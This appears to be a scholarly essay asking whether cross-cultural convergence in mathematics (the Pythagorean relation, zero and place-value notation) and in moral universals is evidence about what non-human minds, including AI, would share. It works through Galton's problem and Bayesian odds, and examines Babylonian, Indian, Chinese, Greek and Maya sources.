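# Independent mathematical discovery and moral universals across human cultures: how strong each convergence is and what it predicts for non-human minds

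## How agreement between separate cultures counts as evidence

An independent discovery in mathematics is a result that one tradition reaches without receiving it, directly or indirectly, from another. A moral universal is a moral rule or value that exists in all, or nearly all, human societies. In both cases, people who lived far apart came to agree. Babylonian scribes used the relation between the sides of a right-angled triangle more than a thousand years before Pythagoras, after whom it is now named, and writers in India and China also knew it. Astronomers in Kerala, in south-west India, found infinite series (sums of endlessly many terms that settle on a definite value) that Europeans found later. Ethnographers report that most societies think it good to help relatives and return favours. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the records of 60 societies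 for seven such rules and found no society that treated any of them as bad.

*Moral Epistemology* (Clarke-Doane 2014) notes that philosophers have compared moral with mathematical knowledge since Plato. They still disagree about whether the comparison works, and Gill, in *Morality is not like mathematics*, thinks it is weak. Evidence from separate cultures adds an empirical side to the comparison. In mathematics, the argument is that matching results across cultures point to a subject matter that is the same for everyone, including non-human minds. *Alien Truth* (Graham 2022) concludes that intelligent beings elsewhere would have the same mathematical truths as we do, because those truths hold by definition. This reasoning doesn't depend on history, but history can check it, since if any mind can discover these truths, people should already have done so more than once.

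The moral argument has the same structure. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that societies have moved towards liberal values because people were discovering moral truths. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) describes and rejects this claim. If Huemer is right, a sufficiently intelligent alien or machine might discover the same truths.

### Agreement, truth and transfer

Each of these arguments contains three claims: that people agree, that what they agree on is true, and that other minds would agree too. The claims are easy to confuse, but one doesn't guarantee the next.

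People can agree on something false. Observers all over the world see the moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, although it isn't. The agreement comes from the human visual system, and a creature with different eyes and a different brain might not share it. Different minds can also agree on something because it is useful, without anyone having found a truth. *Social interdependencies*, a study of the evolutionary roots of morality, predicts some adaptive morality in every species whose members depend on one another, with a depth and reach that vary with those dependencies. Intelligent aliens who lived in groups might then have rules against cheating much like ours, because cheating causes trouble in groups.

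Arguments from moral agreement to moral truth involve moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes this as independence from human practices and thinking. Hopster notes that realists also hold that people have at least some access to these truths. Without any such access, the existence of moral facts would give no reason to expect people to agree about them.

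The main rival to a realist account of a shared belief is a debunking explanation, which explains why people hold the belief without requiring it to be true. Suppose parents who felt bound to care for their children left more surviving descendants than parents who didn't. That would explain why nearly everyone believes in a duty to one's children equally well whether or not the duty exists. The belief might still be true, but its popularity would no longer count as evidence for it. Debunkers need not claim that natural selection directly produced every moral opinion. Darwin described the widening of moral concern from the tribe to all nations, and *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* sketches how debunkers might argue that selection may have influenced these wider sympathies indirectly, even if it did not shape the sympathies themselves.

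Even if a moral claim is true, the orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that other intelligent minds would act on it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to reach ends. His examples include a very capable artificial mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on an island. He argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, because an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how common they would be among aliens or the machines people actually build.

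Some writers on AI seem to take the last step for granted. According to *Societal and technological progress* (2025), much work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", roughly that good reasoners will end up agreeing. The paper declines to adopt this axiom for any kind of question, including factual ones. That is a choice of starting point, though, and cases are still needed to show how much convergence there is.

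### Four tests for a case

How strongly agreement between groups counts as evidence depends first on whether they reached it independently. Convergence is when separate groups independently arrive at the same result or rule. The alternative is diffusion, where a result or rule spreads from one group to another through contact or common descent.

Agreement is specific to the extent that two groups would be unlikely to match by chance or through vague wording. If two texts give the same numerical relation between the sides of a triangle, the match is hard to attribute to chance, whereas two societies that both approve of "loyalty" may approve of quite different conduct. Describing things more abstractly can nearly always produce more agreement, but it makes that agreement less specific. For example, some societies accept polygamy and others condemn it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy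 describes a possible realist reply that both verdicts might follow from a more basic principle that all societies accept, applied in different conditions. That reply may be right, but anyone who makes it should say what the shared principle forbids, because it would be unsurprising to find a principle everywhere if it fit every marriage custom equally well.

Coverage is about the groups that could have reached the result and did not, and it is hard to decide which groups could have. A people with no interest in computing astronomical tables did not fail to find the Kerala series, because the question never came up. Clarke-Doane similarly argues that disagreement should be measured as a proportion of the people who have a view. By that measure, mathematics appears to contain more disagreement than its reputation suggests, since few people have any opinion about which axioms are true and those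 few disagree sharply. Derek Parfit's defence of moral realism also depends on coverage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it premature to draw antirealist conclusions from the disagreements of moral philosophers, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time. That is reasonable, but if ethics has not yet had a fair chance to converge, its present state cannot be much evidence for convergence either.

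Separate cultures could agree on a result because it is true, because they all had the same practical need, because of a feature of human psychology, or because of some mixture of these. A prediction about non-human minds depends most on the cause, because the agreement should extend to minds on which the same cause acts, and there is no particular reason to expect it to go further.

### A worked example

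An example with invented numbers shows how the first three tests interact. Suppose a tradition has a 0.5 probability of finding a certain result if something beyond local accident pushes people towards it ("push"), and a 0.05 probability if nothing does ("accident"). One find then favours push over accident by 10 to 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.05). The ratios for independent finds multiply, so four finds favour push by 10,000 to 1. If one tradition made the find and three others copied it, there is only one independent find, and the evidence stays at 10 to 1.

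These figures multiply whatever odds a person begins with. Someone who starts at 100 to 1 against push ends up at 100 to 1 in favour after four independent finds. After one find and three copies, the same person should still be at 10 to 1 against.

Misses are evidence against push, so a list of successes without a count of failures can mislead badly. A tradition that could have found the result misses it with probability 0.5 under push and 0.95 under accident, so each miss multiplies the odds in favor of push by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. One miss makes little difference, but ten misses reduce the 10,000 to 1 odds from the four independent finds to about 16 to 1, and the fifteenth miss turns the odds against push.

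Vague wording weakens the evidence by making accidental matches more likely. If a tradition would match the wording by accident with probability 0.4 instead of 0.05, each find favours the push hypothesis by only 1.25 to 1, and four independent finds favour it by about 2.4 to 1.

Nobody knows for certain whether there was copying. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the four traditions were in touch, so that a find by one would have reached the rest. The odds in favour of push then drop from 10,000 to 1 to about 130 to 1. With a 10% chance of contact, they drop to about 21 to 1. Four separate lucky finds are so improbable under accident (about six chances in a million) that even a remote possibility of copying explains the match better than luck does. This is why historians of mathematics can spend decades on whether a manuscript or a traveller made a particular journey. For the same reason,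 a lack of evidence for transmission is much weaker evidence for push than good evidence that there was no transmission.

The example gives every tradition the same chances, though some had far more mathematicians or better records than others. It also treats copying as automatic, though people often ignore foreign ideas they meet. Finally, it doesn't account for historians noticing and writing about matches, some of which would occur by luck. If there were a thousand possible results, and each tradition had a 0.05 probability of reaching any given one by accident, two traditions that never met would still share two or three on average.

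The largest omission is that "push" groups together different causes. The truth of a result could push people towards it, but so could a shared environment, such as fields that need measuring, or a shared psychology. If each of these explanations predicts a find with probability 0.5, every find counts equally for all three and every miss counts equally against them, so even a thousand more finds would not help us tell them apart.

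Hopster asks whether moral convergence is evidence for moral realism if moral divergence is evidence against it. To some degree, it must be. If a hypothesis predicts agreement and becomes less probable when agreement is absent, it must become more probable when agreement is found. But the agreement also supports every other explanation that predicted it. It favors realism over these rivals only if realism made the agreement more likely than they did, and determining that requires evidence about what caused the agreement.

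### Galton's problem

Since the 1880s, anthropologists have worried about how to tell independent inventions from copies. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* to the Anthropological Institute in London, which published it the next year. He had tabulated the marriage and descent customs of about 350 peoples and looked for "adhesions", customs that occur together more often than chance would explain. More than thirty peoples named a parent after a child, so that a man became "father of Mary". Among 53 of the 350, by Tylor's count, husbands ceremonially avoided their wives' relatives. If the two customs were unrelated, they should have coincided among four or five peoples (Tylor's figure was four), but he found fourteen. From patterns like this he hoped to infer "causes acting over the whole range of mankind".

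The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that some of Tylor's peoples might have taken their customs from a common source (*Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*). *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) reports his point that such customs would be duplicate copies of one original. Fourteen coincidences might go back to three or four that spread as peoples divided, moved and borrowed from their neighbours. Galton's problem is the general difficulty that societies that share ancestors or neighbours do not count as separate pieces of evidence.

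The problem persists. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of Italy and Spain, which researchers often treat as two independent cases although 80% of their vocabularies overlap. Bromham and colleagues reanalysed published claims that heavy exposure to parasites shapes a country's culture. Once they accounted for relatedness and proximity, the links with authoritarianism, democracy and language diversity became weak or vanished. They point out that leaving out these corrections means making a strong assumption, that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe.

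Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If *n* societies fall into clusters of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between members of a cluster, they carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) unrelated societies. Sixty societies in clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about eleven unrelated ones. Careful sampling reduces Galton's problem but does not remove it. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists use for such comparisons, avoids immediate neighbours, and the 60-society sample that Curry and colleagues used was also designed to limit the problem. Yet Bromham and colleagues cite analyses in which around half the variables in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample still show signs of shared descent or geography.

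The problem is harder for moral universals. Statistical corrections for relatedness rely on differences between related societies, and there are none when every society has the rule. All living people descend from common ancestors. If those ancestors already had duties to kin, every society on record could have inherited them, and the whole sample might amount to one independent case. Even then, persistence would be some evidence. People abandon customs all the time, so something probably sustains a rule that lasted while its holders spread into deserts, forests and eventually cities, but its persistence doesn't show what. Mathematical results such as infinite series are too recent to have been inherited this way. Agreement on them could instead come from contact within recorded history, and historians can at least look for the route.

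Artificial minds raise the same problem of copying. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, regards the ethics of present AI systems as an extension of their designers' ethics, which reaches the systems through human text and training on human ratings. Lu reserves "AI's own ethics" for a system that could derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them on reflection. If this is right, a chatbot that condemns theft is like the three copying traditions in the worked example, and its agreement with us does not change the odds.

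## The Pythagorean relation in Babylonia, India, China and Greece

In a right-angled triangle, the square of the longest side (the hypotenuse) equals the sum of the squares of the other two, or a² + b² = c². The simplest whole-number case has sides of 3, 4 and 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Documents from ancient Babylonia, India, China and Greece contain this relation, so it is a natural first test of the claim that separate cultures find the same mathematics. All four traditions certainly knew the relation, but probably not all of them discovered it independently.

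### What each tradition had

The oldest evidence comes from Mesopotamia (roughly modern Iraq) in the Old Babylonian period, the early second millennium BC. The historian of mathematics Jens Høyrup, in *Pythagorean “Rule” and “Theorem”*, counts eight relevant texts. One of the earliest, Db2-146, comes from the city of Eshnunna and dates from about 1775 BC. It concerns a rectangle with a diagonal of 1.25 and an area of 0.75 (in modern decimals, since the scribes counted in sixties). The scribe squares the diagonal to get 1.5625 and subtracts twice the area, leaving 0.0625, which is the square of the difference between the two sides. The sides therefore differ by 0.25, and a standard procedure gives them as 1 and 0.75. He uses the Pythagorean relation only to check his answer, adding the squares of the two sides and taking the root, which gives 1.25 again.

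Other scribes used the relation to solve problems. In one, a pole about 3 metres long stands against a wall, its top slips down 0.6 metres, and the scribe calculates that its foot moves out 1.8 metres. In *Pythagoras's rule* (2015), the mathematician David Mumford is most impressed by MS 3049, a tablet from Uruk in the 17th century BC. Its scribe calculates the distance through a gateway in a thick wall, from a bottom corner on the inside to the opposite top corner on the outside. He has to use the relation twice, first to find a diagonal across two of the dimensions and then to include the third.

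Plimpton 322 is a much more famous tablet. Robson (2001), in *Neither Sherlock Holmes nor Babylon*, places it in the city of Larsa, in the 60 years or so before Hammurabi of Babylon captured the city in 1762 BC. Each of its fifteen rows gives the short side and the diagonal of a right-angled triangle. The first row has 119 and 169, and the long side, which is not on the surviving part of the tablet, is 120. The squares of 119 and 120 are 14,161 and 14,400, which add up to 28,561, the square of 169.

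Numbers like these are much less likely than 3-4-5 to fit the relation by chance. Near 25, neighbouring square numbers are about 10 apart, so the squares of two small numbers have roughly a one in ten chance of adding up to another square. Near 28,561 the squares are about 338 apart, and for the fourth row of the tablet (12,709, 13,500 and 18,541) they are about 37,000 apart. Someone could also find 3-4-5 by laying out rods on the ground, without suspecting a general relation, but could not find the fourth row that way. The scribe's mistake in the thirteenth row is also informative, because he wrote 25,921, the square of 161, where the short side should be 161. Robson's explanation is that he forgot to take the root.

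In India the relation appears in the Śulbasūtras, manuals for laying out the fire altars of Vedic ritual. The builders had to change an altar's area while keeping its shape, which is hard without some geometry. Staal (1999), in *Greek and Vedic Geometry*, reports that Baudhāyana's manual may date from before 500 BC, while Mumford gives the usual date as about 800 BC. A later manual by Āpastamba, summarised by Heath (1925) in *The Thirteen Books of Euclid's Elements*, lists cord lengths for making right angles, among them 5-12-13, 8-15-17 and 12-35-37. It also states in general terms that the square on the diagonal of a rectangle equals the sum of the squares on its two sides. No surviving Old Babylonian tablet contains such a general statement.

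Chinese writers named the two shorter sides *gou* ("hook") and *gu* ("thigh"). The terms refer to an upright and its shadow, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Zhoubi Suanjing* (2025). The *Zhoubi suanjing*, a work on astronomical calculation, uses the relation. Tradition links the book to the Zhou dynasty, which ended in the third century BC, but the earliest known mention of the book dates from AD 178, according to MDWiki's *Zhoubi Suanjing*. The *Nine Chapters*, a mathematical treatise with a chapter on right-angled triangles, is more securely dated. Volkov (2012), in *Recent publications on the early history of Chinese mathematics*, puts its compilation in the first century AD at the latest. In one of its problems, which UC Irvine's *Ancient Chinese Mathematics* works through, a bamboo 10 *chi* tall snaps and its top touches the ground 3 *chi* from the base. It broke at a height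 of 4.55 *chi*, so the broken piece is 5.45 *chi* long, and 4.55² + 3² = 5.45².

Scholars disagree about how much earlier the Chinese had the relation. The oldest known Chinese mathematical treatise, the *Suanshu shu*, comes from a tomb that archaeologists think was sealed in 186 BC or slightly later, according to *An Elementary Research of the Unearthed Mathematics Book, Suanshu Shu*. Cullen (2002), in *Learning from Liu Hui?*, notes that the treatise does not use the relation, even in problems about sawing a square beam out of a round log, where one might expect it. He takes this as a rough sign of when such reasoning began in China. Mumford replies that the Qin rulers had burned older books, so the contents of one tomb are a poor guide to what people had known. Guo, in *A discussion on the significance of the discovery of mathematics bamboo slips*, argues from several other finds that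 the main methods of the *Nine Chapters* existed before the Qin unified China in 221 BC.

The Greek evidence is Proposition 47 in Book I of Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC. Late writers credit the discovery to Pythagoras, who lived more than two centuries before Euclid. Heath concedes that no surviving Greek text from the first five centuries after Pythagoras attributes this or any other specific great geometrical discovery to him, but sees no sufficient reason to reject the tradition.

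People often add Egypt to the list because of a popular belief that Egyptian "rope stretchers" made right angles with a cord knotted at intervals of 3, 4 and 5. The evidence for this is weak. In Berlin Papyrus 6619, a scribe splits an area of 100 into two squares whose sides are in the ratio 3 to 4 and gets sides of 6 and 8, so he knew that 36 + 64 = 100. But neither that papyrus nor the similar sums Heath cites from another one involves a triangle, and Heath found no evidence that the Egyptians knew the 3-4-5 triangle was right-angled. Mumford cites a more recent review in which Annette Imhausen also doubts that they knew the general relation. Mumford suggests that Old Kingdom builders could have laid out squares without calculation, by making all four sides equal and then both diagonals equal.

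### What Plimpton 322 was for

The triangles on Plimpton 322 get steadily narrower from the top row to the bottom, which has encouraged people to see it as a trigonometric table. Mansfield and Wildberger (2017), in *Plimpton 322 is Babylonian exact sexagesimal trigonometry*, defend a version of that idea in which exact ratios of sides replace the angles used in modern trigonometry.

Robson had rejected trigonometric readings sixteen years earlier. She argues that Old Babylonian scribes had no notion of a measurable angle, because they thought of a circle as the figure inside a circumference, not as the figure swept out by a turning radius. A trigonometry without angles avoids part of this objection, but then it is hard to say why the tablet is trigonometry and not just a list of triangles. Robson quotes Høyrup's remark that one might as well call the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 a table of tangents.

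Her own explanation, which builds on a suggestion from 1949, starts from pairs of numbers whose product is 1. For 2.4 and 5/12, half the difference is 119/120 and half the sum is 169/120. For any such pair, the square of half the sum is 1 more than the square of half the difference, so the two results and 1 are the sides of a right-angled triangle. Multiplying the sides in this example by 120 gives 119, 120 and 169, the triangle in the first row of the tablet. Scribes had tables of such pairs and used the same halving procedure in school problems. Robson concludes that the tablet was probably a teacher's list for setting problems about right-angled triangles with manageable numbers.

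Courthouse News reports Mansfield's later argument that a surveyor could have used Plimpton 322 as a reference list of rectangles. He connects it with Si.427, a tablet that shows the boundaries of some disputed land. According to Smithsonian Magazine, whoever drew up Si.427 used triangles with whole-number sides to make those boundaries precise.

Db2-146 and MS 3049 are enough to establish that the Babylonians knew the relation, whatever the purpose of Plimpton 322. Its purpose does matter for judging whether other cultures discovered the relation independently, because surveyors could take a technique wherever they found work, while a list for checking school exercises might never leave the school.

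### A proof by rearranging areas

None of these documents records how anyone first found the relation. The most popular guess is a diagram of one square inside another, which also provides a proof:

1. Draw a square with sides of length a + b.
2. Going round it in one direction, mark a point on each side at distance a from the corner, and join the four points. This cuts off a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b at each corner.
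3. The four triangles are identical, so the figure in the middle has four equal sides of length c. It is a square, because at each marked point its corner and two acute angles, one of each size, make a straight line, and those two angles add up to 90 degrees.
4. The large square minus the four triangles is therefore c².
5. Now slide the triangles together in pairs, to make two rectangles measuring a by b, and put these in opposite corners of the large square. The space left over consists of a square of side a and a square of side b.
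6. Neither the large square nor the triangles have changed size, so the space left over is the same as before, and a² + b² = c².

With sides of 3 and 4, the large square has an area of 49, the triangles take up 24, and 25 remains.

Chinese mathematicians had this diagram and called it *xian tu*. Mumford thinks the *Zhoubi suanjing* contains the proof in a somewhat garbled form, but Cullen translates the key passage differently to refute that reading, so the date of the proof is as uncertain as the date of the relation. It is only a conjecture that the Babylonians had the diagram. Høyrup shows that extending two lines in the figure behind Db2-146 would produce it, and one tablet has the special case in which the inner square sits at 45 degrees, but Mumford notes that no tablet has the general version. Some historians have attributed the same proof to Pythagoras. Heath found this tempting but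 thought the proof had nothing specifically Greek about it. It reminded him more of the Indian mathematician Bhāskara, who drew four triangles inside the square on the hypotenuse and wrote only "see!". Bhāskara was born in AD 1114, well over a thousand years after the Śulbasūtras.

### Rule and theorem

Høyrup distinguishes the Pythagorean rule, a method for calculating a diagonal from two sides, from the Pythagorean theorem, a general statement with a proof. The Babylonian texts are nearly all worked examples. He has no doubt that some general rule lay behind them, but none of the texts contains it as an abstract principle. In Høyrup's terms, the scribes distinguished "right" corners, whose sides could be multiplied to give an area, from "wrong" corners, where that didn't work, but they had no definition of a right angle.

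Euclid defines a right angle and has to assume that all right angles are equal. To prove the relation, he draws squares on all three sides of a right triangle. A line from the right angle, perpendicular to the hypotenuse, cuts the largest square into two rectangles. He shows that each rectangle has the same area as one of the smaller squares by finding two identical triangles, one with half the area of the rectangle and the other with half the area of the square. Every step goes back to a definition, an assumption or an earlier proposition. Høyrup considers this proof fundamentally Greek and incompatible with Babylonian ways of working. In his account, Greek geometers took over the surveyors' methods and asked why and under what conditions they worked.

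Scholars disagree about whether proof was a Greek speciality. Staal says that Indian and Chinese mathematics disprove the idea, whereas Heath saw nothing like a general proof of the relation in Āpastamba's manual. The answer depends largely on what counts as a proof. The square-in-square argument works for every right-angled triangle and gives anyone who follows it excellent reason to believe the result, but it relies on seeing how the pieces fit rather than on stated assumptions. In the surviving record, the relation appears in all four traditions, but only Greek texts deduce it from axioms. The historical evidence therefore gives much better support for the idea that other minds would share the result than for the idea that they would establish it the Greek way.

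### How many discoveries

Of the four, Greece has the weakest claim to independent discovery. The Babylonian scribal schools that taught this material disappeared after 1600 BC, but Høyrup argues that surveyors had their own tradition of geometrical riddles, which survived and left traces in later Babylonian, Greek and Arabic mathematics. He is sure that Greek geometers encountered the rule when they began to study what Near Eastern surveyors knew. If so, the Greeks did not discover the relation independently, although Euclid's proof is original.

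The mathematician Abraham Seidenberg and the historian B. L. van der Waerden argued that Greek and Indian geometry had a common origin. Their best evidence, which Staal sets out, is a method for making a square equal in area to a given rectangle. For a 9 by 4 rectangle, the first step is to cut off a 4 by 4 square, divide the remaining strip into two 2.5 by 4 halves, and move one half to an adjoining side of the square. This makes an L-shape, which is a 6.5 by 6.5 square with a 2.5 by 2.5 square missing from one corner. The second step is to draw a right-angled triangle with a hypotenuse of 6.5 and one side of 2.5. Its third side is 6, and a 6 by 6 square has the same area as the rectangle. Seidenberg found both steps in the Śulbasūtras and in Book II of Euclid. Van der Waerden stressed that other constructions are possible and that this one is fairly complicated, so two peoples would be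 unlikely to choose it by chance.

This is the right kind of argument because it rests on a specific match, but the match may be less specific than it looks. Heath had described the Indian construction decades earlier and thought it less direct than Euclid's. The L-shape also has a Babylonian parallel. On a tablet Robson discusses, the scribe wants two numbers with a product of 60 and a difference of 7. He treats them as the sides of a rectangle, moves half of the excess to make an L, fills in the corner, and gets 12 and 5. Seidenberg and Staal both thought Babylonian mathematics too different in character to be the common source, since it was about computation, not construction. But if Babylonians were already cutting up rectangles this way, much of the resemblance between India and Greece could come from them.

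The older sources that the theory needs are also missing. Seidenberg looked for the origin before the Babylonians, perhaps among the Sumerians. Høyrup finds no sign of the relation in any earlier Mesopotamian text, including problems about rectangles, and thinks that surveyors discovered it between about 2025 and 1825 BC. Van der Waerden later proposed that Greek and Indian geometry descended, like the two languages, from an Indo-European ancestor. Staal develops this idea, proposing that nomads migrating from Central Asia carried altar rituals and their geometry in memory. But he also says that the oldest Indian hymns mention altars only three times and never mention the great brick altar from which most of the interesting geometry came. That altar appears in texts from about 1000 to 800 BC, long after the migrants reached India.

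Mumford's simpler argument for diffusion is that rulers needed people who could measure fields for tax and lay out buildings, so good surveyors would have been in demand abroad and some would have moved. Mesopotamia traded with the Indus Valley, whose cities had regular rectangular streets, and Vedic Indians later lived in the same region. Mumford calls the similarities between the Śulbasūtras and the Mesopotamian tablets stunning, but acknowledges that he is speculating. Nobody can read the Indus script, and roughly a thousand years separate the tablets from the altar manuals. The lists of triangles don't settle the question either. Of Āpastamba's triangles, only 3-4-5 is on Plimpton 322, but the others are all too narrow to fall within the tablet's range.

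There is a reasonable case that India found the relation separately. Its builders needed to change the area of altars, and they used cords instead of calculations in base sixty. Heath concluded that Indian geometry had reached this stage quite independently of Greece, but Babylonia remains a possible source. The relation may also be easier to find than its reputation suggests. The mathematician Dick Palais sent Mumford another proof, in which a line from the right angle, perpendicular to the hypotenuse, cuts the triangle into two smaller triangles of the same shape as the original, with hypotenuses a and b. The areas of the three triangles are proportional to the squares of their hypotenuses, and the two smaller areas add up to the largest, so a² + b² = c². Palais suspects that geometers in many cultures stumbled on this proof. Mumford doubts it, because the argument needs an abstract idea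 of similarity that first appears in Greece.

Mumford treats China as a separate discovery, given its distance and its very distinct culture, and prefers a date early in the first millennium BC. One of his reasons for the early date is that it would be bizarre if the Chinese had missed a rule that every other culture at their level used. That reason can't be used here, because it assumes that cultures at a similar level find the same rule, which is the claim being tested, and Egypt may be a counterexample. If Cullen's later date is right, borrowing is somewhat more plausible, because China had regular contact with Central Asia by the first century BC. But nobody has produced a document or a distinctive shared method showing that the relation came from the west.

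The likely number of independent discoveries is therefore between one and three, and the best guess is two, in Mesopotamia and China. With the invented probabilities from the earlier worked example, two discoveries give a ratio of 100 to 1, and counting Egypt as a failure to discover the relation lowers it to about 53 to 1. Greece is excluded because of a surveying tradition that Høyrup can trace in texts. India is uncertain because the constructions are similar and a trade route existed, but no text connects the two. The case for a separate Chinese discovery rests mostly on distance and the lack of evidence of borrowing.

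## Zero and place-value notation

The scribe of Plimpton 322 wrote his numbers in place-value notation, in which the value of a sign depends on its position. Modern numerals work the same way. The 2 in 2,106 means two thousand, and without the zero a reader would take the number for 216. Place value and zero each appeared in more than one civilisation. Their reinvention is a different kind of evidence from the rediscovery of the Pythagorean relation, because a way of writing numbers isn't true or false.

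### Three things called zero

Babylonian scribes wrote 1 as a wedge and 10 as a hook, repeated these signs up to 59, and started again in the next place, which counted sixties. The place after that counted 3,600s. For most of their history they had no mark for an empty place. An essay from Rutgers University gives an example from Plimpton 322, a number written as two hooks and nine wedges. It means 29 there, but the same signs could mean 1,209 (20 × 60 + 9) or 36,609 (10 × 3,600 + 10 × 60 + 9).

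According to MacTutor's *A history of Zero*, the Babylonians worked like this for over 1,000 years, and there is no evidence that the ambiguity bothered them. English speakers also use context to tell whether "three fifty" means £3.50 for a bus fare or £350 for a flight. A tablet from the city of Kish, perhaps from about 700 BC, marks the empty place with three hooks, and by about 400 BC scribes were using two small wedges. They could then write 3,645 as 1, mark, 45 (1 × 3,600 + 0 × 60 + 45), which distinguished it from 1, 45 (105). The mark was closer to punctuation than to a number. Outside astronomy, scribes did not put it at the end of a number, so 1 and 60 still looked the same.

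Zero can also be a numeral that stands alone, as an answer to the question "how many?". Joseph (2008), in *A Brief History of Zero*, describes an Egyptian bookkeeper's record from about 1700 BC with the sign *nfr* in the columns where income and spending were equal. Egyptian numerals had no place value, so this sign had no gap to fill. The Maya of Central America had a zero that looked like a snail's shell, and used it in Long Count dates, which count the days from a fixed starting point. In the date 9.8.0.4.13, for example, the numerals count five different periods:

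| Period | Days in each | Count | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| baktun | 144,000 | 9 | 1,296,000 |
| katun | 7,200 | 8 | 57,600 |
| tun | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| uinal | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| kin | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The date is therefore 1,353,693 days after the start. A strict base-20 system would have 400 days in the third unit, but 360 is closer to a year. Joseph notes that because of this irregularity, adding a zero to the end of a Maya number does not generally multiply it by 20.

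If an inscription names each period beside its count, the other numerals keep their meaning without the zero, which only records that there are no tuns. If the scribe leaves out the names, each numeral's position has to show which period it counts, and dropping the zero would shorten this date to 67,773 days. In *The Comparative History of Numerical Notation*, the anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis (2003) calls even the notation in the Dresden Codex, a Maya book, only "quasi-positional", and thinks its zero still just recorded a missing count. Joseph believes that a set of numerals could not have gained a zero symbol without place value. MacTutor reports that the Maya had a zero before they had place value, which is a problem for this view.

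In India zero became a number that people could calculate with. An astronomical work from around 550 defined a constant as "sixty minus zero", according to *The Bakhshālī Manuscript* (Plofker, Keller and colleagues, 2017). The mathematician Brahmagupta went further in 628, writing what Smithsonian Magazine's *Carbon Dating Reveals the History of Zero Is Older Than Previously Thought* describes as the first text about zero as a number. MacTutor lists his rules, including that a number minus itself is zero, zero minus a negative number is positive, and any number times zero is zero. He left a number divided by zero as a fraction with zero underneath, and wrote that zero divided by zero is zero.

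Most of these rules follow from ordinary arithmetic. For example, zero equals 0 + 0, so 5 × 0 must equal 5 × 0 + 5 × 0, and only zero equals twice itself. But the rule that 0/0 = 0 conflicts with the usual method of adding fractions, a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd. If 0/0 were 0, then 1 + 0/0 would be 1. But the method turns 1/1 + 0/0 into (1 × 0 + 0 × 1)/(1 × 0), which is 0/0, so the sum would also have to be 0. Later mathematicians dropped the rule and left 0/0 undefined.

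### How often place value arose

Chrisomalis compared more than 100 notations from the past 5,000 years and identified seven that people almost certainly invented independently: those of Egypt, Mesopotamia, Shang China, the Maya, the Indus Valley, the Inka and the Bambara of West Africa. Only the Inka system, which recorded numbers as knots on cords, had place value from the start. The others were additive, meaning the reader adds up the values of the signs, as with Roman numerals.

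He also found ten cases in which people turned an additive notation into a positional one, but several of the inventors already knew a positional system. Greek astronomers took their positional system from Babylonia, and some medieval Europeans devised positional Roman numerals after Indian numerals had reached them. The best candidates for independent invention are the Babylonians, the Maya, the Indians, the Inka and the Chinese, who were calculating with rods in columns for units, tens and hundreds by about 300 BC. The inventors of the rod system knew other numerals, but Chrisomalis sees no evident influence from those numerals on the system.

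The Maya case is stronger evidence of independence than anything in the history of the Pythagorean relation. China was far from Babylonia, but travellers could cross the land between them. The Maya had no known contact with Eurasia before Europeans arrived, more than a thousand years after they first used zero. The Inka also had no known contact with Eurasia before then, and Chrisomalis (2010), in *Miscellaneous Systems*, judges that their cords apparently arose independently of any other system.

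It is much less certain that India invented zero independently. Greek astronomers adopted the Babylonian system for fractions and wrote a small round sign in empty places, as Ptolemy did in about AD 130. Indian astronomers learned from Greek ones, and MacTutor reports that many historians think the Indian zero developed from this sign. The Rutgers University essay quotes the historian Karl Menninger, who thought the Greco-Babylonian model "triggered the final spark".

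On the other side, Plofker and colleagues point to Indian sources with no obvious link to Greek astronomy. Writers on poetic metre used a symbol or blank called *śūnya* ("empty") in counting arrangements of syllables, a subject whose founding text dates from before the Common Era. Several texts from the early centuries AD describe counting rods or tokens placed in separate positions for units, tens, hundreds and thousands. This system represents whole numbers in base ten, so it doesn't look like a copy of Greek base-sixty fractions. But it is several centuries later than the Babylonian mark, and someone could have borrowed the principle and changed the base.

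India may also have borrowed place value from China, because the rods resemble the Chinese ones. A course text from Lumen Learning reports a suggestion that Chinese travellers brought counting boards to India. It also reports Joseph's alternative, that an Indian fascination with very large numbers led to place value. The shared base ten is weak evidence of copying, because Chrisomalis finds that inventors tend to take the base of their notation from their spoken numbers, and people in both countries already counted in tens. Leaving a gap for an empty place, as people calculating in China did, is also an obvious thing to do with rods. Borrowing from China is possible, but the resemblance is not specific enough to make it likely.

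### The date of the Bakhshali manuscript

In 1881 a man digging near Bakhshali, in what is now Pakistan, found a mathematical manuscript on birch bark with many zeros in it. In a 2017 announcement, *Carbon dating finds Bakhshali manuscript contains oldest recorded origins of the symbol*, the University of Oxford described it as the oldest record of the modern zero symbol. Oxford had carbon-dated three leaves to 224–383, 680–779 and 885–993 CE.

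Plofker and colleagues objected that leaves dated centuries apart had the same handwriting, and that a problem about mixing gold alloys started on the "third-century" leaf and continued on the "eighth-century" one. They argued that a scribe had written the manuscript as a single work, so it could be no older than its youngest leaf. They also disputed Oxford's view that its zero was only a placeholder, citing the text's instruction "having added unity to zero".

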